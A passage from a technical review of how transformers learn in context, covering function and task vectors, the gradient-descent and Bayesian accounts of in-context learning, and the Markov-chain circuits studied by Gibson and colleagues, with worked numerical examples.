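Here $T$ is the model, $S$ the examples and $x$ the query. One part of the network, $\mathcal{A}$, compresses the examples into a task vector, and another part, $f$, applies the vector to the query without using the examples again.

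A model that can still attend to its examples could ignore the vector, so another test made the vector conflict with the examples. The examples turned verbs into the past tense, while the inserted vector came from a task that asked for "-ing" forms. The model produced the "-ing" form 95 percent of the time. In two similar conflicts, it followed the vector 77 and 78 percent of the time. Inserting the vector overwrites the residual stream, which deletes whatever the examples had already contributed at that position. The test therefore shows that the later layers seldom reread the examples after the overwrite, but not how much those layers relied on the examples before it.

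Todd and colleagues give three arguments that a function vector does more than make certain words, such as capital cities or plural nouns, more likely. The neatest uses antonyms. If adding a vector $v$ to the representation of a word always gave its opposite, then "big" plus $v$ would be "small", and "small" plus $v$ would be "big". Adding $v$ twice would therefore change nothing, so $v$ would have to be zero. Yet one antonym vector works in both directions, so the model must do more with it than add it to the word's representation.

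They also built substitute vectors that favoured the same 100 top words as the originals. For antonyms, accuracy without examples was 48.2 percent with the original and 4.8 percent with the substitute. For capitals, it was 83 percent with the original and 58 percent with the substitute, though the substitute's results varied a lot between runs. Information about what kind of word to produce evidently helps a model much more with capitals than with antonyms.

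Their third argument is that function vectors have almost no effect in late layers. A vector that favoured certain words directly should work there too. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers a computation in the middle layers, much as a computer program uses a reference to a function to call it. The FV heads only select the procedure, and they may do so in the same way for every task, even though finding a capital and forming a plural need different steps.

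### Different jobs among the task heads

Summing ten heads into one vector hides any differences between them. To label film reviews, for example, a model has to recognise that the answer is either "positive" or "negative" and learn which reviews get which label. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for separate heads for these two jobs.

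Each label has a direction in the residual stream that raises its logit. Call this direction $u_y$ for label $y$, and let $\Pi$ be the projection onto the space that the directions of all the labels span. The two scores for a head with output $a_h$ are

$$\text{recognition}(h)=\lVert \Pi a_h\rVert,\qquad \text{learning}(h)=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y'\neq y}\;a_h\cdot(u_y-u_{y'})}{\lVert \Pi a_h\rVert}$$

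where $y$ is the correct label and $y'$ runs over the wrong ones. A head that raises the logits of "positive" and "negative" equally can have a high recognition score, but its learning score is zero. A head with a high learning score mostly raises the correct label relative to the others.

Yang and colleagues tested the scores on seven classification datasets, mainly in Llama 3 8B, with eight examples in each prompt. Removing the top 3 percent of recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were permitted labels from nearly 100 percent to about 20. Removing the top learning heads instead reduced this share by only about 10 percent but reduced accuracy by about 30 percent, so the model usually still answered with a permitted label, but more often the wrong one.

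Induction heads resembled recognition heads. The top tenth of induction heads ranked on average around the 80th percentile for recognition, but only around the middle for learning. This fits the capital-city prompt, where copying earlier answers can indicate that a city should come next, but not which one.

Yang and colleagues also summed the outputs of each type of head and added the resulting vectors to prompts without examples. On the classification tasks, vectors from recognition heads restored the accuracy that models had with examples. Vectors from learning heads worked best for writing a positive or negative film review, a task with no fixed set of answers. The contents of a function vector may therefore depend a good deal on the task.

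When Yang and colleagues replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1", removing the recognition heads hurt performance only slightly. They expected this, because they had picked those heads using the original labels. But the model still has to recognise that "0" and "1" are the possible answers. If other heads do this, recognition isn't confined to one small, fixed set of heads.

A head can also respond to the task and push against the correct answer. The FV score won't select such heads, because it keeps those that raise the probability of the correct answer most. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, searched for both kinds with prompts like this one:

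```
3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,
```

The hidden rule is that a pair gets "A" if its sum is above 7, so the answer is "A". Wang kept the last pair fixed, changed the rule behind the examples, and measured how much each head contributed directly to the resulting change in the margin. A head is a "writer" if it contributed at least 5 percent of the change, and a "canceller" if it pushed at least that strongly in the opposite direction. There were 54 writers and 27 cancellers across two families of rules and three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, counting a head twice if it qualified in both families.

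On 500 new prompts per setting, zero-ablating the writers lowered the margin by 0.25 to 0.99 nats. Zero-ablating the cancellers raised it by 0.13 to 0.29 nats and improved accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In the smallest model, on one rule family, the two effects were −0.25 and +0.29 nats, and removing all fourteen heads in both groups together left the average margin unchanged. Someone who ran only that combined test could easily have concluded that none of the heads mattered.

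The cancellers can also help the model. When Wang removed one group of them in a test on antonyms, the logit of the correct answer fell by 1.56.

These findings need some caution because the models chose correctly between two labels only 55 to 61 percent of the time, so they had barely learned the rules. With mean ablation, removing the cancellers still raised the margin in every setting, but the change in accuracy ranged from −0.2 to +7.4 points. Wang also selected heads by their direct effect on the labels, and doesn't know how much these heads overlap with those Todd and colleagues' score would select. Researchers don't yet agree on one test for an "FV head", and *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) uses a third criterion, how far a head's output on a task deviates from a mean-field prediction.

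### From single examples to one vector

Todd and colleagues averaged over 100 prompts, but a model answering a question has only one prompt to work with. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, asked how the examples in a single prompt combine into a vector. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and prompts of three, five or ten examples. To isolate one example's contribution, they blocked attention so that the last token could read only that example and the query, and then summed the outputs of the FV heads. They tried to rebuild the vector for the full prompt from these pieces:

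$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector from the $i$th example alone, and the weight $w_i$ depends only on the example's position, so it is the same for every prompt in a batch. The cosine similarity between the rebuilt and actual vectors averaged at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction. Adding the rebuilt vector to a prompt without examples also reproduced most of the original vector's effect. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) had conjectured the same structure, a linear combination of the examples.

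Some examples are more informative than others, though. The pair "put" and "put" fits "give the past tense", but it also fits "repeat the word". Wang and colleagues built prompts in which about two thirds of the examples were ambiguous in this way. One past-tense task had ten examples, three of them unambiguous. When the researchers blocked attention between examples, those three received 32 percent of the FV heads' attention to examples, about what an even split would give them. In the intact model, where later examples can attend to earlier ones, those three received 61 percent. Earlier layers must therefore have compared the examples before the FV heads attended to them.

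Unlike induction heads, the FV heads attended more to examples that revealed the task, whether or not these resembled the query. Wang and colleagues tested this by corrupting the information that guides the last token's attention. In most ambiguous tasks, replacing the examples disrupted this pattern more than replacing the query item did, with tasks about capital letters the main exception. On ordinary prompts without ambiguous examples, the FV heads mostly attended more to recent examples, so it is unclear how much this selection matters in everyday use.

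### Whether the vector stands for the task itself

If a function vector encodes "antonym", it should be roughly the same however the prompt asks for antonyms. Todd and colleagues had some evidence for this, since vectors from their standard prompt still worked with 20 other templates, but these mostly changed labels and punctuation, such as "Input:" for "Q:". Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) varied the prompts more in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. They presented each of seven relations, including antonyms, translation and plurals, as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. They tested four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 1,050 prompts.

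For the same relation, the function vectors from open questions were nearly orthogonal to those from multiple-choice questions. But vectors for *different* relations were very similar within one question type, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B. These vectors therefore seem to encode mostly the question format.

Opiełka and colleagues then searched for heads that do represent the relation regardless of format. They compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts and checked whether the outputs were more alike when the prompts shared a relation. They call the sum of the outputs from the highest-scoring heads a concept vector. These heads are in similar layers to the FV heads but are mostly different ones. The top 20 heads of each type had between zero and four in common, depending on the model.

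To compare the vectors' effects, they gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts that mixed examples of antonyms and French translations and ended with a word such as "salty". Without an added vector, the model was more likely to output the French word. The table shows which token gained most when they added an antonym vector, and by how many percentage points.

| Prompts that the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
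|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions, French | "su", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The piece "su" begins a French word for the opposite of salty, and the bracket begins an answer in the multiple-choice prompts. The function vectors carried the prompts' language and format along with the relation, while the concept vectors gave much the same result each time.

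The concept vector had minimal effect on prompts without examples and could only strengthen a task that the prompt already contained, which counts against calling it the real task representation. Patching across formats also picked out the same FV heads and none of the concept heads. So the heads that cause the behaviour stay the same between formats, but the vector they write changes. Opiełka and colleagues don't yet know whether concept heads detect the task for the FV heads to carry out, or form a separate backup circuit.

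*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extended Todd and colleagues' procedure from examples to other prompts that convey a task, such as instructions. According to Opiełka and colleagues, it found that different ways of prompting the same task give different causal representations. If so, a task has several function vectors even within one model.

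### Tasks that one vector does not carry

Function vectors give much lower accuracy than examples do on some tasks that models easily learn from examples. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J lists of words and asked for an answer based on the last word. The table compares its accuracy with ten examples and its accuracy with only a function vector. The last column shows its accuracy with a vector built from three simpler ones. To get the last country's capital, they added the vectors for "copy the last item" and "give the first country's capital", then subtracted the one for "copy the first item".

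| Task | Ten examples | Function vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise the last word | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Capital of the last country | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Past tense of the last verb | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Plural of the last noun | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| French for the last word | 45% | 16% | 6% |

For capitals, the combined vector outperforms the ten examples, which supports the idea that choosing a word and transforming it are separate operations. Although GPT-J learns the past-tense task almost perfectly from examples, the vector recovers only a fifth of that performance. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector has formed only if it outperforms the model without examples and comes close to the model with them. By this standard, the past-tense and plural tasks in the table have no single vector, at least not in the ten heads that Todd and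 colleagues used.

In GPT-J, the vectors also had little effect on some simpler tasks: finding synonyms, naming an athlete's sport, changing a first letter to lower case, and judging sentiment. The sentiment result is notable because that task is close to the `foo`/`bar` prompt. Yang and colleagues did restore accuracy on classification tasks, but they used newer models and more heads.

Hendel and colleagues tested only simple tasks with one-token answers, and they think more complex tasks may need more than a single vector. A model could also already do most of the tasks in this literature, so a compact vector can point to an existing ability. When the labels are invented, the vector itself would have to contain the pairing of labels and meanings.

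How the model computes the vector also remains largely unexplained. Hendel and colleagues said in 2023 that they had no mechanistic account of how the vector forms or how the model uses it, and *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* called the mechanism poorly understood in 2025. Wang and colleagues have since shown how the contributions of single examples combine, but not how one example produces its contribution. The pair "France: Paris" fits at least two tasks, because Paris is both the capital and the largest city of France, and the earlier layers have to turn a few such pairs into a vector for capitals.

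## The case that the model runs a learning algorithm or Bayesian inference

The pairs "France: Paris" and "Japan: Tokyo" are in effect a tiny training set. A statistician could fit a model to them, or work out which of the tasks she already knows probably produced them. Some researchers think that transformers do one or the other during the forward pass. They first ask what the network computes from its examples, and then which heads compute it. Most of the evidence comes from prompts made of numbers, because researchers can calculate the best possible answer to these prompts and compare it with the network's answer.

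### One attention head as one step of gradient descent

Gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network. It measures the error and moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Suppose a prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the query 3. The simplest model of such data has one weight $w$ and predicts $y = wx$. Its error on the examples is

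$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2$$

At $w=0$ the derivative of this error is $-\sum_i x_i y_i = -(1\cdot 2 + 2\cdot 4) = -10$. One gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.2 therefore moves the weight from 0 to 2, and the prediction for the query is 2 × 3 = 6.

An attention head can reach the same answer without ever computing the weight. Let its query be 3, its keys the inputs 1 and 2, and its values the outputs 2 and 4. The scores are 3 and 6. If the head uses them directly, without softmax, it adds up 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, and an output matrix that multiplies by 0.2 turns this into 6. The two calculations differ only in where the brackets go:

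$$\Big(\eta \sum_i y_i x_i\Big)\, x_q \;=\; \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i x_q)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $x_q$ is the query. The left side is gradient descent, which learns a weight and applies it to the query. The right side is attention, which compares each input with the query and sums the outputs, weighted by those comparisons. The identity also holds for vector inputs, with dot products replacing the products of inputs.

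Removing softmax matters because, with softmax, the head would put about 95 percent of its weight on the second example and return 3.9. No weighted average of 2 and 4 can reach 6 unless the output matrix scales it up.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, set out this construction and extended it to several layers. (They average the error over the examples, so the step size above would be 0.4 in their notation.) In their version, each layer also subtracts from every example's output the part the fitted model already predicts. With a step of 0.1, the first layer in effect learns a weight of 1 and predicts 3. This reduces the outputs 2 and 4 to 1 and 2. The second layer learns from these reduced outputs, adding 0.5 to the weight and 1.5 to the prediction. The network's weights stay fixed, and only the data in the residual stream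 change.

### What trained networks compute

The construction shows that a transformer *could* run gradient descent. Whether training produces such a transformer is a separate question.

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on prompts of this kind. Each input was a list of 20 random numbers, and each prompt had its own 20 hidden weights. They compared the network with least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest total squared error. With 20 examples, just enough to determine the weights, least squares makes no error, and the network's normalised squared error was 0.02. With 40 examples, the network's error was 0.0006. Memorising weights from training can't explain this, because even the closest of the 32 million weight vectors used in training would leave an error of about 0.2.

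One of Garg and colleagues' simpler baselines averages the products $y_i x_i$ and applies the result to the query, which is one step of gradient descent from zero. It did far worse than the trained network, so the network's twelve layers must do more than a single step. Garg and colleagues also trained networks on data from small decision trees. These networks beat standard tree-fitting algorithms, something gradient descent on a linear model of the raw inputs couldn't do.

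Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, asked which textbook method a trained network most resembles. One of their candidates was ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty for large weights. For a single weight, it gives

$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the outputs and $\tau^2$ the variance of the hidden weights across prompts. With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and $\tau^2 = 1$, the two examples above give 10/5.25, or about 1.90, a little below the 2 that fits them exactly. This penalty is also the one a Bayesian would choose if weights and noise both follow normal distributions.

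On noiseless problems with eight weights, a 16-layer network matched least squares to within a squared error of 0.01. When there were too few examples to determine the weights, it behaved as if it had chosen the smallest weights that fit, as least squares does. On noisy problems, the ridge regression penalty that best described the network was the Bayesian one at every noise level tested. The closest algorithm depended on the network's depth. One-layer networks came closest to a single step of gradient descent but did not match it well, networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares.

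Akyürek and colleagues then trained probes, small networks that read a given quantity from the activations. The sum of the products $y_i x_i$ became readable around layer 7 and the fitted weights around layer 12. This is decent evidence that the network fits a model, but it doesn't show which method the network uses, since gradient descent and a direct solution both need that sum first.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single attention layer without softmax, a network small enough that they could compare weights as well as outputs. After training on problems with ten inputs and ten examples, its weights matched the hand-built ones up to a rescaling. Averaging the two sets of weights gave a network with the same error. The trained and hand-built networks also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training, which would be unlikely if the two methods only happened to agree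 on familiar data.

The deeper networks outperformed plain gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for the shape of the error surface. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) describes a similar variant, which rescales the gradient by different amounts in different directions. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their results to explain only a limited part of ICL and say gradient descent may be one of many methods behind it.

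### Inference over possible tasks

A Bayesian gives each possible task, such as "name the capital" or "name the largest city", a probability, updates these probabilities with every example, and averages the tasks' predictions. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, write this as

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

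where a concept is whatever hidden property of a document shapes its text, such as its task or genre.

Suppose there are only these two tasks, and they start out equally likely. Under each task, its correct answer has a probability of 0.9, and the other task's answer has a probability of 0.05 where the two differ. After "France: Paris", the tasks are still equally likely. After "Australia: Canberra", the probability of the capital task rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05), or about 95 percent. For "Turkey:", the prediction is then Ankara with probability 0.86 and Istanbul with probability 0.09.

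Xie and colleagues argue that a model learns to do Bayesian inference from ordinary text. A Wikipedia biography might go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model that infers the kind of document will predict the next word better. A few-shot prompt of names and nationalities is odd text because it jumps from one person's nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues prove that with enough examples the predictions become optimal anyway, if each example reveals more about the concept the examples share than the odd format obscures. The proof assumes that documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which generate text by moving between unseen states, and that the language model has learned this mixture perfectly. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the theorem therefore doesn't cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

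They also trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, on small synthetic datasets of this type. Both learned in context. Since the LSTMs did so without a transformer's attention heads, the Bayesian account can't by itself identify a circuit.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) explains that if a model minimises its expected loss over many tasks, its predictions must be the Bayesian ones. A network that trains well will therefore make roughly Bayesian predictions, whatever its internal mechanism. The interesting cases are those where a network departs from the Bayesian prediction.

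Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found such a case. They trained transformers on noisy regression with a limited set of $M$ weight vectors, so the loss-minimising predictor only ever considers those. If $\mathbf{w}^{(i)}$ is the $i$th vector in the set, this predictor uses

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\,\mathbf{w}^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - \mathbf{w}^{(i)}\cdot\mathbf{x}_j\big)^2\Big)$$

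Suppose the examples are again (1, 2) and (2, 4), but training only ever used the weights 1 and 4. The total squared errors are 5 for weight 1 and 20 for weight 4, so with $\sigma^2=0.25$, weight 1 gets practically all the probability. The predictor therefore predicts 3 for the query 3, even though both examples fit a weight of 2, which would give 6. Ridge regression, which treats every weight as possible, predicts 5.7.

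With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the predictor that knows only those tasks, and they failed on new ones. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. The effect of further training also reversed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that threshold, more training on the same tasks brought the network closer to the first predictor, while above it, more training brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though its training loss was then higher than necessary.

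Raventós and colleagues found that a transformer did better on new tasks than a predictor that spreads some probability around each training task, even with the best amount of spread. This suggests that the network doesn't simply blur thousands of tasks together. Insufficient training also seems an unlikely explanation, because training a smaller model four times as long didn't move its threshold.

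"Non-Bayesian" in their title means only that the networks depart from Bayesian inference over *the tasks they were trained on*, since ridge regression is Bayesian too. If we can choose the assumed tasks after seeing the network's behaviour, a great many predictors will count as Bayesian, so calling a network Bayesian is not very informative.

### Whether pretrained language models do the same

Almost all of this evidence comes from networks trained only on the kind of problem they were later tested on. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that language models learn from ordinary text, which rarely looks like a list of input-output pairs. Showing that some weights implement gradient descent does not show that pretraining produces them.

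They also compared the hand-built weights with those of LLaMA 7B. By their count, the construction requires more than 99.99 percent of the entries in its key and query matrices to be zero, and LLaMA's matrices have far fewer near-zero entries. This objection seems weak, because von Oswald and colleagues note that only certain products of the matrices have to match. Rotating the keys and queries together fills the matrices with nonzero numbers without changing the attention scores. A stronger objection is that the construction's output matrix divides by the number of examples, but a language model's fixed weights have to work for any number of examples.

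Their argument about the order of examples is more serious. Gradient descent on a batch adds up the examples' contributions, so their order can't matter, but language models often answer differently when the order changes. Akyürek and colleagues' construction processes examples one at a time, so order can affect its result. But in LLaMA 7B, reordering eight news-classification examples changed the in-context predictions more than it changed the results of training on the examples in sequence.

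In a language model, however, each token's vector depends on the tokens before it, so reordering the examples changes the vectors that represent them. A later head could add up these vectors without regard to order and still produce a different answer. The order effect therefore rules out gradient descent on fixed inputs, but not on representations built by earlier layers. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that MLPs can supply such representations for curved functions.

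Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA on the same one to eight examples they used in prompts. They compared the two methods on accuracy and the ten most probable next tokens. The results clearly differed, and by more than the results for two orderings of the same prompt. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. On news classification, it reached 42 percent accuracy with 8 examples and 69 percent with 512, and they describe the 69 percent as comparable to prompting with a few examples.

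This is good evidence against the strong claim that a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning the model. It is weaker evidence against the claim that a small model inside the activations does the learning. To test that second claim, the researchers fine-tuned the value matrix of a single layer, guessing that the small model might be there, and they acknowledge that they couldn't search all the possibilities.

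The Bayesian account can be tested in a similar way. If the order of examples carries no information, a Bayesian's predictions must have the martingale property, which means that they may change as data arrive, but the Bayesian can't expect them to change in a particular direction. Suppose a model gives the next coin toss a 0.6 probability of heads. If a head would raise this prediction to 0.7, a tail must lower it to 0.45, so that the expected prediction stays at 0.6 (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.6). According to *Learning Source Structure* (2026), a 2024 study found that language models violate this condition. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports that the study concluded that the models' ICL is not Bayesian, but *AutoElicit* itself tests whether ICL is Bayesian separately for each task.

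The violation is hard to explain away for coin tosses. It is less decisive for prompts in general, because order carries information in ordinary text, and a model that has learned this might reasonably treat a reordered prompt as different evidence. Yet accuracy depended on the order of the examples even in the synthetic data of Xie and colleagues, where the theory was supposed to apply.

Later work mostly keeps the Bayesian description but defines its scope more carefully. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) divides prediction error into the model's distance from the ideal Bayesian predictor and the uncertainty that remains even for that predictor after so few examples. Only the first part reflects how well the model learned. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* describes "wind tunnel" tests from 2026 that compare small transformers with exact Bayesian answers, and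 concludes that they can match well on controlled tasks. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) addresses the objection that networks face the same problems in training and testing. Its network trains only on synthetic sequences that contain no language, then predicts real text from context alone. This separates training from testing cleanly, but the network is not a language model pretrained on text.

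### When an algorithm competes with a circuit

A prediction rarely identifies the procedure behind it. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), five procedures from this section give only three different answers to the query 3:

| Procedure | Fitted weight | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step of size 0.2 | 2 | 6 |
| One gradient step of size 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
| Least squares | 2 | 6 |
| Ridge regression, $\sigma^2/\tau^2 = 0.25$ | 1.90 | 5.7 |
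| Bayesian inference over the weights 1 and 4 | 1 | 3 |

More prompts would distinguish some of these procedures, but not all of them. Gradient descent that starts from zero and runs long enough at a suitable step size reaches the same weights as least squares. When several sets of weights fit, both methods give the smallest. So a deep network that matches least squares might solve the problem directly or take many small steps. Akyürek and colleagues distinguish the kind of solution a network computes from how it computes it, and most of their evidence concerns the kind of solution.

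An account of what a network computes is compatible with a circuit explanation, because some circuit has to do the computing. Suppose each word in `plum boat sock plum` has its own direction at right angles to the others, and each word is an input whose output is the next word. One gradient step of size 1 from zero then predicts the vector for `boat`, because the query `plum` has a similarity of 1 with the earlier `plum` and 0 with everything else. An induction head does the same thing. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that induction heads may be a special case of gradient descent, and their two-layer network has a similar layout to the induction circuit. Its first layer merges each input with its output, and its second takes one gradient step.

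For a single step, "gradient descent" and "match and copy" can describe the same circuit. They differ from the second step, when gradient descent subtracts what it has already predicted and learns from the remainder. Suppose a prompt repeats the same complaint ten times with the label `bar`. A head that adds up labels by similarity counts it ten times, while gradient descent that runs until it fits the examples reaches the same solution as it would with one copy. One could also look for the subtraction inside the network. Gao and Gao looked for a gradient-like step in their lookup circuit and found none.

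The Bayesian account competes with a circuit explanation only if it specifies where the network stores the probabilities of the tasks. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) takes a step towards this by treating both examples in a prompt and vectors added to the activations as influences on a language model's inference over concepts. A function vector might then encode how probable each task is. If so, a prompt that leaves "capital" and "largest city" equally likely should produce a vector between the two tasks' vectors, and moving it towards the "capital" vector should shift probability from Istanbul to Ankara by a predictable amount when the model is asked about Turkey. Without such a claim, Bayesian inference is compatible with one circuit or several. The small networks of Gibson and colleagues, for example, match Bayesian predictors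 but use different circuits.

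## The case for several circuits that depend on task and training

Researchers who train small transformers and analyze their internals often find that one network can learn in context in several ways, and that the data and the length of training determine which one it uses. Gibson and colleagues provide the most detailed example. They drew $K$ random Markov chains over ten states. A Markov chain gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state. Each training sequence came from one of the $K$ chains and was at most 256 states long, and the network had to predict every next state. $K$ was fixed within each training run but varied between runs, mostly from 8 to 1,024.

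The network can memorise the training chains, work out which one produced the sequence, and recall that chain's probabilities. Alternatively, it can generalise by estimating the probabilities from the sequence itself, and only this works on a chain that wasn't in the training data. Either approach can use how often single states occur (one-point statistics) or which states follow which (two-point statistics), so there are four possible strategies.

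### Four predictions for one sequence

A short sequence with three states is enough to tell them apart:

```
A B A C A B A
```

In the sequence A B A C A B A, A appears four times, B twice and C once. A network that generalises from single states therefore predicts A with probability 4/7, B with 2/7 and C with 1/7, whatever the current state is. A network that generalises from pairs uses only the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. The current state is A, and the earlier As were followed by B, C and B, so this network predicts B with probability 2/3 and C with 1/3.

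To see what a memorising network would do, suppose training used just two chains. In chain X, A leads to B or C with equal probability, and B and C always lead back to A. In chain Y, the next state is A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1, regardless of the current state. The pairs in the sequence strongly favour X, giving it a probability of about 98 percent, because A follows every B and C. The single-state counts slightly favour Y, giving it a probability of 54 percent. The network averages what the two chains predict after an A, weighted by these probabilities.

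| Strategy | What it takes from the sequence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | How often each state occurs | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 2-Gen | What followed the current state earlier | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| 1-Mem | Which chain fits the single-state counts | 33% | 39% | 28% |
| 2-Mem | Which chain fits the pairs | 1% | 50% | 49% |

Gibson and colleagues add one to every count before converting the counts to probabilities, so that no state gets a probability of zero, even in a short sequence. With three states, their version of 2-Gen would give B a probability of 1/2, C 1/3 and A 1/6.

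Memorising helps when the chain is familiar. With 128 chains, the ideal 2-Mem predictor gets close to its best performance after about 100 states, while 2-Gen needs about 10,000 to become comparable. The trained networks' predictions were nearly always close to those of one of the four ideal predictors, and the training loss plateaued near these predictors' losses.

### A circuit for each strategy

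To trace the circuits, Gibson and colleagues treated the network as a graph with 23 connections between its parts. They mean-ablated the connections one at a time and kept those whose removal changed the predictions most. They then ablated all the others at once and checked how well the remaining circuit reproduced the predictions. They found a different circuit for each strategy:

- For 1-Gen, the first attention layer averages over all the states so far, and the first MLP turns this average into a prediction. The current state plays almost no part.
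- For 1-Mem, the first attention layer computes the same average, but the two MLPs combine it with the current state to recall a chain's probabilities.
- For 2-Gen, the first attention layer attends to the previous state, and the second attends to the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current one.
- For 2-Mem, the first attention layer again attends to the previous state, but the second averages over the whole sequence.

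The 2-Gen circuit is a statistical induction head, which does the same matching as an ordinary induction head and then averages over all the matches. At the final A of the example, it puts a third of its attention on each of B, C and B, which gives exactly the 2/3 and 1/3 above. In the traced circuit, most of this runs through the first MLP, which a textbook induction head doesn't need.

The 2-Mem circuit encodes, pools and decodes. The first MLP turns each neighbouring pair into a vector, the second attention layer averages these vectors, and the second MLP combines the average with the current state:

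$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i),\qquad \hat\pi_n=\psi(s_n,\varphi_n)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the encoder, $\varphi_n$ the average after $n$ states, $\psi$ the decoder, and $\hat\pi_n$ the predicted probabilities for the next state. The encoder has to be nonlinear because if $\lambda(\text{A},\text{B})$ were the sum of a vector for "A came first" and a vector for "B came second", the average would record how often each state occurred but not which state followed which.

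Gibson and colleagues call $\varphi_n$ a task vector, after the vectors that earlier work extracted from language models, because it is a compact code for the chain that later layers apply to the current state. To test this, they replaced the average from one chain's sequence with the average from another's, and the network then predicted the next state using the second chain's probabilities. They also trained linear decoders on the vectors, and the results suggest that the vectors encode the probabilities in the Bayesian account, which are those of each memorised chain, rather than the frequencies of the pairs. They write that nobody had yet found the circuit that produces task vectors in large language models, and suggest that it may have the same three stages.

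The traced circuits are cleanest at the extremes, in networks trained on 32 chains (the memorising circuits) and 1,024 chains (the generalising circuits). With 64 or 128 chains, the 2-Mem circuit needed many more connections to work well, although patching the task vector still had the expected effect.

The 2-Mem circuit can also generalise. Gibson and colleagues built a minimal version that could only encode, pool and decode, so it could not form an induction head. When they trained it on enough chains, with a pooled vector of about 100 numbers or more (room for a ten-by-ten table of probabilities), it came close to the 2-Gen predictor on new chains as well. So a perfect match with 2-Gen wouldn't prove that a network uses an induction head.

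### What decides which circuit forms

All the networks began with 1-Gen. What came next depended on the number of chains:

| Chains in training | Order of strategies |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | 1-Gen, then 1-Mem, then gradually 2-Mem |
| About 94 to 7,000 | 1-Gen, then abruptly 2-Gen, eventually 2-Mem |
| More than about 7,000 | 1-Gen, then abruptly 2-Gen for good |

The threshold at 94 chains arises because two circuits compete during training. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer with more chains. Whichever circuit predicts better first gets more weight in the output, which leaves less gradient for the other to learn from. Of 64 networks trained on 94 chains from different random starts, some formed an induction head early, others never did, and few fell in between.

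Two interventions support this explanation. When Gibson and colleagues slowed only the learning of previous-state attention in the first layer, leaving the architecture and forward pass unchanged, the threshold roughly doubled. Giving the second MLP the identity of the chain, which speeds up memorisation, raised the threshold about tenfold.

The threshold of 7,000 chains is an estimate based on networks that generalised first. These networks took longer to start memorising when there were more chains, and a curve fitted to the delays goes to infinity at about 7,000. A second estimate, based on the share of chains the networks memorised, is about 5,000. The network's capacity to recall chains seems to set the threshold. In the minimal version, removing one hidden layer from the decoder cut the number of chains the network could usefully memorise by a factor of ten, while adding a layer to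 the encoder made almost no difference.

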